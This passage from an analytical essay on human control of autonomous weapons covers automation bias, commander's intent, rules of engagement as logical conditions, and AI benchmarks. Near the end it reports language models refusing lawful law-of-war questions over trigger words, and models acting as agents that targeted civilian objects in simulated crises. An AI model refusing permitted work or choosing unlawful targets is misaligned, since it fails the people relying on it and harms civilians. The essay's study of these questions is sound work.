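Both groups also failed to switch after correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and had no reason to switch. They report 516 trials for cadets, which is close to the expected number if they counted every easy round with AI advice.

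*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in a simulation of drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Each participant saw eight images, marked as enemy or civilian, for 650 milliseconds each, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot that had described itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. In both experiments, the participants who changed their answer had been less confident in their first one.

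The tasks differ in many ways, but one difference probably explains much of the gap. Kahn's participants could check the advice in the rounds that counted, and Holbrook's had only a fading memory. Neither experiment reproduced real targeting, and Holbrook's participants were civilians. Still, the results suggest that an approval adds a human reason only when the approver has evidence of her own. The crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any. (Very brief approvals became a public issue with press reports about targeting in Gaza, whose accuracy Kahn and colleagues doubt.)

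What people say about their trust in a machine is a poor guide to how they act. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant reported following the machine blindly, but probably few of Holbrook's participants would have reported it either. Better software may not help, because Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

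### Training, design and time

Many specialists reply that armed forces can restore judgement by training operators, improving what they see and giving them time. The cadets are the best evidence for training. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent), while the public made almost no distinction. A sensible approver would make that distinction. But the cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, and they took the test three years after the public did. They also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public, which is close to guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, though they do not claim to have shown that training caused it.

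CSET finds a similar contrast between the Army and the Navy, which trained its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement and warned them that IFF equipment could fail. Operators who rely on their own judgement can still be wrong. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a military aircraft descending.

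Training also can't supply information that the display leaves out. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control over Patriot and expected this to need new software and displays as well as new training. ARI argues that by the time a weapon enters service, its design has largely fixed the conditions for meaningful oversight. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the participants were planning healthy meals, not operating weapons.

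The evidence on whether more time improves operators' decisions is mixed. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a non-military experiment, people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong AI advice but also rejected more good advice. Higher stakes tended to make them defer more to the AI when it was wrong. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the track had been a real missile, the delay could have killed the air-defence battery's crew. A planner considering a strike on a building can seldom claim the same urgency, and the law requires her to verify the target.

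### A weapon that does exactly what its operator wants

Devitt (2022) argues that an operator is blameworthy only if she understood the situation, was able to intervene and decided freely. Devitt distinguishes "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, from "cooked" ones, good people whose armed forces put them in situations where they cannot decide well. Training, design and time to decide help the second group.

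They do nothing about an operator who understands the situation, has plenty of time and chooses wrongly. Suppose she destroys a bridge her commander wanted to keep, fires across a border her orders forbid her to cross, or attacks a man she knows to be a civilian. The weapon tracks her reasons perfectly, and a more responsive one would only carry out her choice more reliably.

The weapon also cannot simply enforce the commander's plan, since another operator may hold fire on a bridge because refugees have just started to cross it. To judge either operator's decision, one has to know what the commander wanted the bridge for, and what the rules and the law allowed.

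## Commander's intent

The commander's intent is a short statement of a military operation's purpose and the result wanted. Commanders normally give it along with an order, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the order no longer fits what they find. It is one step further from the weapon than the operator's decision. Officers relied on it long before they could delegate to machines, because they had to delegate to people who were out of contact.

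### Mission command

Current Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues quote it, defines intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". US Army manuals have usually listed purpose, key tasks and end state. The purpose is why the operation is happening, the key tasks are what the force as a whole must do to succeed, and the end state is how things should stand when the operation is over.

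Commander's intent is part of mission command, in which leaders set the aim and the acceptable risk and let subordinates work out the method. The Australians describe mission command orders as "what not how". They also make initiative a duty, so a subordinate who sees that the plan has failed is supposed to look for another way to reach the end state within the commander's intent.

The practice goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army and its *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Devitt cites as a warning the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where British forces used a detailed, phased plan instead of mission orders, which nearly led to disaster. NATO and most Western armies now profess mission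 command. However, Hepworth and colleagues cite research that found considerable differences in how they practise it, so anyone who wants to extend the doctrine to machines has no single practice to copy.

### A bridge left standing

Suppose a brigade commander wants to keep enemy tanks west of a river until Friday, when reinforcements arrive. A lieutenant has orders to blow up a bridge at dawn. When she gets there, she finds that the river is so low after a dry month that tanks can ford it two kilometres upstream, and that a friendly company on the west bank still needs the bridge to get back. Destroying the bridge would satisfy the order, but it would strand the company without delaying the tanks. She leaves it standing, lays her mines on the track from the ford, and reports to the commander as soon as she has a signal.

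Most commanders would approve of what the lieutenant did. She noticed something nobody had told her to look for. Because she knew the bridge mattered only as a crossing for tanks, she could see that destroying it no longer served the purpose. She then found another task that served it, was within her means and broke none of her limits. Her report gave the commander a chance to overrule her.

To do the same, a missile aimed at the bridge would need a sensor that registers the ford, some representation of why the bridge matters, a model of how crossings affect the enemy's movements, a set of permitted alternatives and a rule for when to ask. With only the first three, it could at least call off its attack, which would be enough to save the company. Moving the mines is different because a machine that picks a new place to strike has itself decided to use force, while one that holds back because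 the purpose has lapsed leaves that decision with people.

Hepworth and colleagues imagine a machine with more freedom, an uncrewed ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier from a battle to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes: a fast one over open ground, a slow and well-hidden one, and one in between, which the commander chooses. The spoken order puts concealment before speed and requires the vehicle to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down without needing permission, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Later, a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

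This purpose is unusually easy to give to a machine. Saving the soldier, staying hidden and avoiding delay all have measurable proxies, and the vehicle's overrun of two percentage points is in the same unit as the commander's limit. The vehicle also carries no weapon. An armed drone that lost its link could follow the same logic and widen its search area by 7 percent because the tanks were not where the commander expected. But it might then attack people in a place that nobody had checked, and the commander's later approval would come too late to protect them.

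In a 2020 assessment, R. J. Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could work with intent, mission orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all three answers to "yes", provided initiative stays within set bounds. They base this on their story, which is weak support because they chose how it would end.

### Turning purpose into settings

A weapon usually receives a commander's intent in pieces. Miller's *Command Responsibility* describes a hypothetical weapon that finds enemy tanks by itself and destroys them with guided missiles. It has proved reliable in tests, though it is slightly more likely than a person to mistake something else for a tank. The brigade commander could use such a weapon to help hold the river, but she would have to turn her purpose into settings.

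The commander would start by limiting the weapon to an area and a time, which Miller, a US Army lawyer, treats as the minimum. She could confine it to stretches of road far from any town, run it at hours when few civilians travel, and put up roadblocks to keep people out. She would choose the boundary based on who she expects to be inside it. If the friendly company withdraws along that road, her expectation becomes false, but the boundary stays where it was. She would set the time limit by when she expects reinforcements, which is Friday. If they come on Wednesday and attack westwards, the weapon will still be searching the road for tanks and may find theirs.

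A target list identifies particular objects, which may not stay recognisable. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to take cover. US policy classes a weapon as only semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual targets or the "specific target group", but does not make clear how tightly the operator must define that group. If the drones now hunt for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, the article says, they arguably break the link with the original human judgement. The reason for attacking may also no longer apply, because the formation mattered only while it was heading for the river, and a tank hiding in a wood may not be.

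*Priorities* leave out the reason for the ranking. The brigade commander might put tanks above lorries because tanks are more dangerous. But if the river were high and the enemy brought up lorries carrying a portable bridge, those lorries would be the most important targets in the valley. The lieutenant would see this at once, but the weapon would still rank tanks first.

Abort conditions cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Miller discusses one of the most predictable, in which the enemy jams the link between a weapon and its human supervisor. If the mission would be lawful without supervision, the commander can instruct the weapon beforehand to carry on. Otherwise she has to instruct it to stop attacking. She gives either instruction without knowing what will be happening when the link fails.

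She could also tell the weapon to hold fire whenever its software reports low confidence, but the software can report high confidence and still be wrong. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95 percent confidence that it has detected an enemy truck when it has detected cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The figure measures how well the image fits the model, so a rule to hold fire below 90 percent would not prevent this attack.

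An *objective function* is the quantity that software tries to maximise. To express a commander's purpose this way, someone has to choose something countable. If the brigade's software scores the number of tanks destroyed, a column that turns back without a fight adds nothing to the score, though the commander wanted exactly that. The score would be highest if many tanks came to the river, which she hopes to prevent. Errors of this kind can also be hard to spot. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function gives too much weight to familiar data when the vehicle chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers might think it has grown fond of the sergeant.

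Spoken or written orders, read by a language model, could convey the most about the commander's intent, because she can say why she wants the tanks stopped. The vehicle in the evacuation story repeats its orders back, as a junior officer would. This confirms that it received the words, but doesn't show what it would do at the ford. The lieutenant interprets her orders using years of training alongside the people who gave them, and the orders don't include that background.

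Hepworth and colleagues admit that researchers measure shared understanding only on the human side, and that the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". They also expect that someone will have to encode the intent in a form a machine can act on. Their candidates include a formal vocabulary of roles, effects and constraints, and a swarm command language inspired by Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language. Each would narrow the commander's words again, and she may not see what the encoding leaves out.

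### The American position

The United States bases its case against the phrase "meaningful human control" on the commander's intention. According to Miller, its delegation told the UN talks in 2019 that the phrase "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges". In the American view, the important thing is that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders and the operators of weapon systems". This view makes some sense. A homing missile gives its crew less to do in flight than a bomb they have to steer by hand, but it may well hit the intended target more often. The tracking condition would count that as an improvement.

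The Pentagon's own rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft identification experiments and was then in charge of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

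The 2023 text covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Nobody has formally defined that standard. In 2016 the United States explained that it had left the wording flexible because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

According to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement. In Senator Ruben Gallego's (2026) summary of the technical safeguards, weapons must work as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow people to terminate their use and withstand manipulation by an adversary. The power to terminate is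 a form of control, so American practice is closer to its critics' position than the speeches in Geneva suggest.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year, so that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline fell on 3 September, and that week the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* was still urging the Pentagon to go beyond definitions. The 2023 wording may therefore be out of date.

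In the memorandum, the White House asks for military AI that is both "steerable" and "controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. These correspond roughly to intent and control. The White House also wants to ensure that no company can switch off or materially alter a system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A few months earlier, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts, the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that designers' reasons may be among those a weapon should track, but the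 memorandum leaves little room for a supplier's reasons once the military has the system.

Gallego wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a rushed update could limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time.

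The best reason for wanting control as well as intent is that a commander's intentions can change after launch. If she learns that the tanks by the river belong to a unit that is trying to surrender, a weapon without a communications link will still carry out the intention she has given up.

Ramos (2026) objects on different grounds in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to approaching enemy fighters. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines compute but do not judge, and that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

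The story supports only part of this. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own, as tracing requires. But the decision failed to track the facts, even though a person with good information and a clear purpose made it. Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. That is a good argument for using machines to check human decisions, but it doesn't show how well people would check machines.

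### Command in place of control

Some writers who find "control" too restrictive prefer "meaningful human command". Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, is concerned with machines that act too fast for people to follow, and with machines that do so little for so long that their supervisors stop paying attention. Devitt proposes doing the thinking beforehand, with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, in simulations that slow down the fast machines and speed up the slow ones.

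This work leads to an *advance control directive*, modelled on the advance care directive in which a patient records which treatments she would refuse if she could no longer decide for herself. The military version would describe the system, the conditions it can handle and the missions it may carry out. It would also set out the commander's goals, how much risk the commander will accept, who is responsible for which functions, and which records the machine must keep. In operation, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and take the actions that the commander authorised for them.

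This would help a lot with tracing. The commander who signs must know the system intimately, and her superiors must understand its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility. Devitt also borrows the idea of informed consent, so a signature carries little moral weight if the people who prepared the document withheld relevant facts.

The machine does worse on tracking because it cannot depart from its authorised actions. It would destroy the bridge even if the river were dry, unless somebody had thought to simulate that case. Mission command developed as a remedy for this kind of detailed plan. Devitt acknowledges that care directives have often failed to affect the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in advance. In a hospital, a relative or doctor at the bedside can still ask what the patient would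 have wanted, but a weapon without a communications link has nobody in that role.

Another weakness of the analogy is that a patient decides what happens to her own body, while the people near a target have not agreed to the attack. Devitt considers the objection that commanders risk less than patients do, and replies that commanders face legal responsibility and moral injury, the psychological damage of having done or allowed something wrong. Those risks give a commander a reason to be careful, but the people near the target still have no say in the decision.

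Hepworth and colleagues would leave far more to the machine. The commander states the purpose, and the machine works out the method and may even divide the task among other machines. If this worked, the machine would follow the commander's intent more closely than it could under any directive, because it could adapt to circumstances nobody had listed. The approach depends on designers giving the machine constraints and preferences that match the commander's, and Hepworth and colleagues say it is not meant to predict what the machine will do.

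That makes tracing harder. They place accountability "at the gestalt level of a military unit", meaning the unit as a whole, but tracing needs at least one particular person who understands the machine and answers for it. The extensive training with the machines that they recommend would help produce such people. Passing tasks from one machine to another would make such people harder to find.

Of the accounts compared here, Miller's makes the most demands of the commander and the fewest of the machine. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report or punish them. Miller defines meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs to meet this standard. The commander must understand what the weapon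 can and cannot do and pass this on to her forces, be able to limit at least where and when it operates, and be able to investigate when it does something unexpected.

So she has to know what the designers built the weapon to do, what it has done reliably in tests, and how often it mistakes civilian objects for targets. She also has a duty to look for reasonably available information, and cannot rely on assurances from above that she should have doubted. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* adds that she needs to know how the weapon is likely to fail and in what conditions, but doesn't need to write code, just as she doesn't need to know the physics of a bullet. Her knowledge can also go out of date. According to the article, commanders are responsible for overseeing software updates and, if a system has changed substantially, for a new legal review.

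Miller's limits on area and time leave the gaps in tracking already described. Miller would add no-fire areas nearer to towns, and human supervision where the weapon cannot tell tanks from civilian vehicles, so that people can respond to reasons that the machine cannot. The duty to investigate adds a slower kind of tracking, which comes too late for anyone killed in the first mission. If a weapon strikes the wrong thing, the commander must find out why and change how she uses it, so that in the next mission she can respond to a reason that was missed in the last.

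Miller argues that an unintended action can be unforeseeable only the first time it happens. This seems too optimistic for complex software, which can fail in a new way each time. But Miller also insists that investigators be able to reconstruct an AI's decisions, and accepts that commanders may otherwise have to restrict a weapon severely or give it up.

The standard also applies to higher commanders who fail to pass on what they know. On Miller's account, anyone investigating the Patriot shootdowns would have to ask which senior officers knew, or should have known, about the test results that the crews never received.

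## Rules of engagement

A brigade commander who has to hold a river until Friday works under rules of engagement, which come from an authority above her and set out when, where, against whom and how her troops may use force. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* points out that these orders are not themselves humanitarian law. It gives the order at Bunker Hill in 1775 not to shoot "until you see the whites of their eyes" as a possible early example, though it adds, jokingly, that the order was too clear and too brief to qualify.

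### Where the rules come from

Governments generally classify the rules of engagement for real operations. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) wrote the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* to give officers from different countries something they could discuss. It is a public menu of numbered rules with blanks for areas, units and weapons. The four drafters were serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States.

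In the recommended procedure, operations staff draft the rules while planning the operation, with help from lawyers and policy advisers. National authorities then approve them, or the governing body of an organisation such as the UN does so with its members' agreement. Some countries treat the rules as guidance and others as binding orders. General rules can last for years. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), the US standing rules in force that year dated from June 2005. Rules for a single mission may change within a day.

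Rules of engagement are based on law, policy and operational need. A ban on attacking medical personnel comes from humanitarian law. An order to keep ships out of a neighbour's waters may come from a foreign ministry during negotiations, and a ban on warning shots may be purely operational. The operator usually sees only the resulting permission or prohibition.

Policy and operational need often make the rules stricter than the law. The Sanremo menu includes rules that require visual identification, forbid air-to-air attacks beyond visual range or forbid unguided bombs. A commander may order her forces to disable a target that they could lawfully destroy, or forbid any attack in which she can foresee civilian harm. Unobserved indirect fire, such as long-range shelling that nobody watches, needs specific permission. Countries define the term differently, but it might well cover a munition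 that flies out of sight and selects its own target without a communications link.

Rules of engagement may never permit an attack that the law forbids. The authorities who issue the rules must obey the law, so they have no power to waive it for a soldier or a machine. Cole and colleagues also say that if the rules don't mention an action, the commander must assume that she may not take it, except in self-defence.

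Allies can have different rules of engagement. In the handbook's sample table for four countries that search ships together, two may fire warning shots, one needs permission from higher authority, and one is forbidden to fire them. If one of these countries lent an autonomous weapon to another, somebody would have to decide which country's rules to load.

### Zones, identification and approval

A zone rule might let forces fire on specified units that enter an area without permission, or only on those that have ignored a warning to leave. Cole and colleagues stress that declaring a maritime warning zone does not relieve a commander of her legal duties. For example, a fishing boat that drifts into the zone after its engine fails is still a civilian boat.

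Identification rules go beyond NATO's standard of "reasonable certainty" by specifying what evidence the people at the sensors need. A rule may require visual identification alone, or a set number of means from a list that includes IFF replies, thermal imaging, intercepted emissions, acoustic analysis and comparison with known flight paths. It may also forbid the use of information from a particular source. A rule requiring two independent means would prevent a munition that homes on radio emissions from attacking a cheap transmitter on the basis of its emissions alone.

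Higher commanders can also retain a rule, which means it has no effect until a named commander activates it, either case by case or for a set period, area or mission. In the handbook's sample rules for a naval sanctions operation, the operation's commander retains disabling fire, and the commander of the whole multinational force retains the boarding of ships that don't comply. Case-by-case approval effectively rules out an autonomous weapon that has no communications link. Approval for a period or an area allows such a weapon, but the commander then approves attacks without reviewing each one.

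### Hostile intent and self-defence

Forces can also fire in self-defence. The rules for a mission generally do not limit this right, although some countries let commanders restrict it. Cole and colleagues distinguish defence of oneself, one's unit, other specified people and the nation. The right arises from a *hostile act*, meaning an attack, or *hostile intent*, meaning the threat of an imminent attack.

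Hostile intent requires both the capability to attack and the intention to do so. The person deciding must reasonably believe, based on all the facts known at the time, that an attack is imminent. Possible signs include aiming a weapon, flying an attack profile, closing to an aircraft's weapon-release range, and passing on targeting information. According to the handbook, no checklist can conclusively determine whether hostile intent exists.

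A crew with enough time can test its suspicion that an aircraft is hostile. It can radio the aircraft or give a warning, though a lack of reply is poor evidence of hostile intent, as the Tornado shootdown showed. The crew can also change the ship's course and see whether the aircraft keeps lining up for an attack, since a pilot on his way home has no reason to follow the ship's turn.

The Patriot crew in that case fired in self-defence, but the handbook puts the identification rules in a separate group on targeting in armed conflict. A strict identification rule therefore protects friendly aircraft less than it seems to, because a crew that fears an attack may be acting under the self-defence rules instead.

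Self-defence rules are a poor fit for uncrewed weapons. The handbook's self-defence rules protect people and units, while separate rules for protecting equipment range from banning any force to permitting deadly force. An uncrewed drone under fire looks more like equipment than like a unit. If so, a government that lets the drone shoot back to protect itself is arguably permitting killing to save property. An uncrewed drone can also wait until the other side has fired, which a crew often cannot safely do.

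### One rule as a logical condition

Suppose the authorities above the brigade commander issue a rule for a drone that patrols the road to the river. It may attack a vehicle only if

I ∧ Z ∧ ¬N ∧ (D ∨ H)

The drone must have identified the vehicle (I), and the vehicle must be inside the zone (Z) and not on the no-strike list (N). Its occupants must also either belong to a declared hostile force (D) or be committing a hostile act (H).

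| Term | What a sensor can settle | What depends on data loaded earlier | What calls for judgement about a person's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: identified | Heat, shape, radio emissions | Reference signatures and the required confidence | Little |
| Z: inside the zone | Position | The boundary | None |
| N: on the no-strike list | Position, to compare with the entries | The list itself | None during the flight |
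| D: declared hostile | Vehicle type and markings | The declaration of who is hostile | Little for a marked tank, a great deal for a civilian |
| H: hostile act | Muzzle flash or missile launch | Positions of friendly forces | Whom the person is firing at, and why |

Z is the easiest term to encode. N is harder than it looks because the list can be out of date. A clinic that opened yesterday would not yet be on it, and the formula would treat the missing entry as permission.

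D is harder to apply than it looks, because the handbook's model definition of declared hostile forces includes civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, and somebody has to interpret what a person is doing to recognise one. H also requires interpretation, since a farmer shooting at wild dogs and a sniper shooting at a patrol produce much the same flash. If H referred to hostile intent instead of a hostile act, the only evidence might be a vehicle driving fast towards a bridge.

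The word "or" matters too. Suppose the software wrongly classes 1 percent of civilian lorries as declared hostile and, independently, 1 percent as committing a hostile act. Of 10,000 civilian lorries that pass the other tests, the rule would expose about 200 to attack. Replacing "or" with "and" would reduce that to about one, but the rule would also stop the drone from attacking any enemy tank that wasn't firing.

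Ordinary logic also has no value for "unknown", so the programmer has to choose true or false. The cautious choice, when in doubt, is to treat I, Z, D and H as false and N as true, so that doubt always leads to holding fire. Even then, the formula leaves out much that the law requires. It has no term for a crew that has surrendered or for the people beside the road. The handbook's targeting checklist has 11 steps. Only the first two cover authority under the rules and the no-strike list, and the last permits the attack with an instruction to keep watching and reassess if circumstances change.

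### From the ethical governor to language models

The best-known attempt to build such a rule into a robot is the "ethical governor", which roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed in the late 2000s with US Army funding. It sat between the software that proposed an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. One memory held the law of war and the standing rules, and changing these required two-key permission. Another held the rules for the current mission. The governor blocked any attack that broke a prohibition or that no active rule required. If an attack passed, another routine searched for the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage.

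Arkin's team ran a prototype in simulation. They assumed that accurate target identification, with a measure of its uncertainty, would eventually be possible, so the governor received most of I, D and H as inputs instead of working them out. A rule that *requires* the robot to fire is also odd. Cole and colleagues say that commanders do not use rules of engagement to assign missions or tasks, so a duty to attack has to come from other orders. The part of the design that can only block an attack has held up best.

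Other researchers used formal methods, writing a requirement in mathematical logic and using software to check whether a model of the machine can ever violate it. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes such a check of an uncrewed aircraft against civil aviation's Rules of the Air. These rules run to about 15,000 words, and the researchers formalised only a very small part of them, because formalising them all was impractical and some passages are ambiguous. Rules of engagement are often shorter, but hostile intent is at least as open to interpretation as anything in the Rules of the Air.

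*Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) avoids much of this difficulty. It proposes mission orders that both people and robots can read, with no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions. Each phase of a mission ends in "success", "failure" or "constraint". "Constraint" can mean that finishing the phase would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the robot cannot tell whether it has succeeded, and the orders specify what to do next. Because the phases form a finite diagram, people can test every path before launch and one person can answer for the orders. This works well for Z and for time limits, but it doesn't help a robot decide whether a man with a rifle is hostile.

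A more ambitious proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would turn rules of engagement, targeting directives and commander's intent into executable clauses that a legal officer reviews. For selected kinds of attack, the weapon could fire only if separate software locks for several designated officers all allowed it. This would protect against tampering, because one compromised component could not authorise force. The proposal also describes the result as applying the commander's judgement to each engagement at machine speed. That seems an overstatement, since the locks apply what the commander decided before she knew about the engagement.

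DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to measure how well machines handle such decisions. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, which aims to build benchmarks for how ethically difficult a future use of autonomy is and how ready a given system is for it. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month programme that could give commanders something like the readiness levels engineers use for new technology. DARPA does not appear to have published any results so far.

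*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The models it lists scored between 81.1 and 95.4 percent, where guessing among three options would give about 33. They were better at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values. Some refused to answer lawful questions, apparently because words like "engage" set off their safety filters. Most of the models were small or already dated. The questions about rules of engagement came from a US Marine Corps training text, so they tested knowledge of general doctrine, whereas a weapon would have to apply newly written rules.

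A model that scores well on a test of the rules may still break them. GPT-4o shared the top score in that test. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) used it and two other models as agents in 90 simulated crises, and all three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Since no rule of engagement can permit an unlawful target, each of these choices would have broken any valid set of rules.

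Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. They measured compliance with humanitarian law, which ranged from 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 percent for a small Llama model. Models that complied less often also recognised fewer of the legal limits that applied. Compressing the small Llama model to save memory cut its compliance to 7.5 percent. (Three of the nine models also served as judges, using checklists that military lawyers had written.)

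Stronger models have appeared since, but the small ones matter most here, because a weapon that loses its communications link can use only the models it carries. Running on a gaming laptop, the small models in Li and colleagues' test averaged between 17 and 31 seconds per decision.

### Rules that change during a flight

Commanders change rules of engagement by message. A subordinate requests a rule, a higher headquarters authorises or refuses it, and a further message puts it into effect. Cole and colleagues recommend that each message repeat every rule in force, so that a commander needs only the latest one. This would also suit an autonomous weapon, because replacing the whole set of rules is safer than changing individual rules.

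Someone still has to translate the message into code, and even sample messages contain errors. The opening paragraph of the handbook's sample authorisation lists rule 20C as authorised, but the list below it grants 20D. An officer would notice that 20C was already in force and would probably ask which rule was meant. A program that read only the opening paragraph would miss the new rule, 20D.

A weapon that is out of contact cannot receive changes to its rules, so it keeps following the old ones. The longer it is out of contact, the more likely it is to miss a change. If changes came at random, on average once every ten days, the chance of missing at least one in *t* days would be 1 − e^(−t/10). That is about 2.5 percent for a munition that flies for six hours and 95 percent for an undersea craft on a 30-day patrol. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* sets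 the goal that such craft comply with their commander's intent throughout their deployment, despite their distance from the commander and long periods on station. A craft following month-old rules would be unlikely to meet that goal.

Two Dutch government advisory bodies made the lack of contact part of their definition of an autonomous weapon. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025) quotes the definition, which says that people deploy such a weapon on the understanding that an attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". The rules for such a weapon therefore have to be right at launch and stay right until the attack is over.

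Missing a new prohibition does more harm than missing a new permission, because the weapon may kill people whom its own side has decided to spare, rather than just lose an opportunity. Permissions should therefore expire unless somebody renews them, but prohibitions should not. For example, an undersea craft might have authority to attack for 48 hours after its last contact, and after that only to watch and report. The enemy could exploit this by jamming the link and waiting, and a commander may find that disadvantage too great in a major war. Even with the limit, the craft could act on a cancelled rule for up to two days.

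Miller's test lets a weapon with jammed communications continue its mission if the mission would be lawful without supervision. This test is not enough, because a mission can remain lawful and still break a rule that headquarters issued an hour ago.

### When a rule blocks the commander's purpose

The handbook's sample messages show what should happen when a rule hinders a mission. In them, a naval force is enforcing UN sanctions against a country called Alpha. Smugglers are using the territorial waters of a neighbour, Bravo, whose warships also harass the force. The commander asks for permission to use deadly force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission, and to enter Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling. Each request has to explain why she needs the rule and what will happen if she doesn't get it. Her superior grants the first request and refuses the second.

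She then has to stay out of Bravo's waters, even though her purpose is to stop the smuggling and most of it may be happening there. A commander may tighten the rules she receives but cannot authorise her forces to exceed them. Her intent can therefore remove attacks from R but cannot add any. The first version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), similarly used the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent together as the standard for unacceptable collateral damage.

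A weapon in the same position should hold fire, report which term of the rule blocked the attack, and pursue the purpose only by means the rules allow. It should treat no answer as a refusal, unlike the medical vehicle that Hepworth and colleagues imagine.

Holding fire can also lead to deaths. Suppose the enemy parks its bridging lorries 200 metres outside the drone's zone and jams the link. The drone leaves them alone, the tanks cross that night, and the brigade loses people it could have saved. The authorities can prepare for this by giving the brigade commander a retained rule before the operation, such as one letting her extend the zone by a kilometre. She could activate it before launch if she expected jamming. The authorities should not leave the drone to infer that they would have agreed to the extension.

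Such an inference requires the reasons behind the rule, which the weapon's sensors often can't detect. The superior refused entry to Bravo's waters because the UN Secretary-General was about to take diplomatic action, and no sensor off Bravo's coast could have picked that up.

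## Political objectives and the control of escalation

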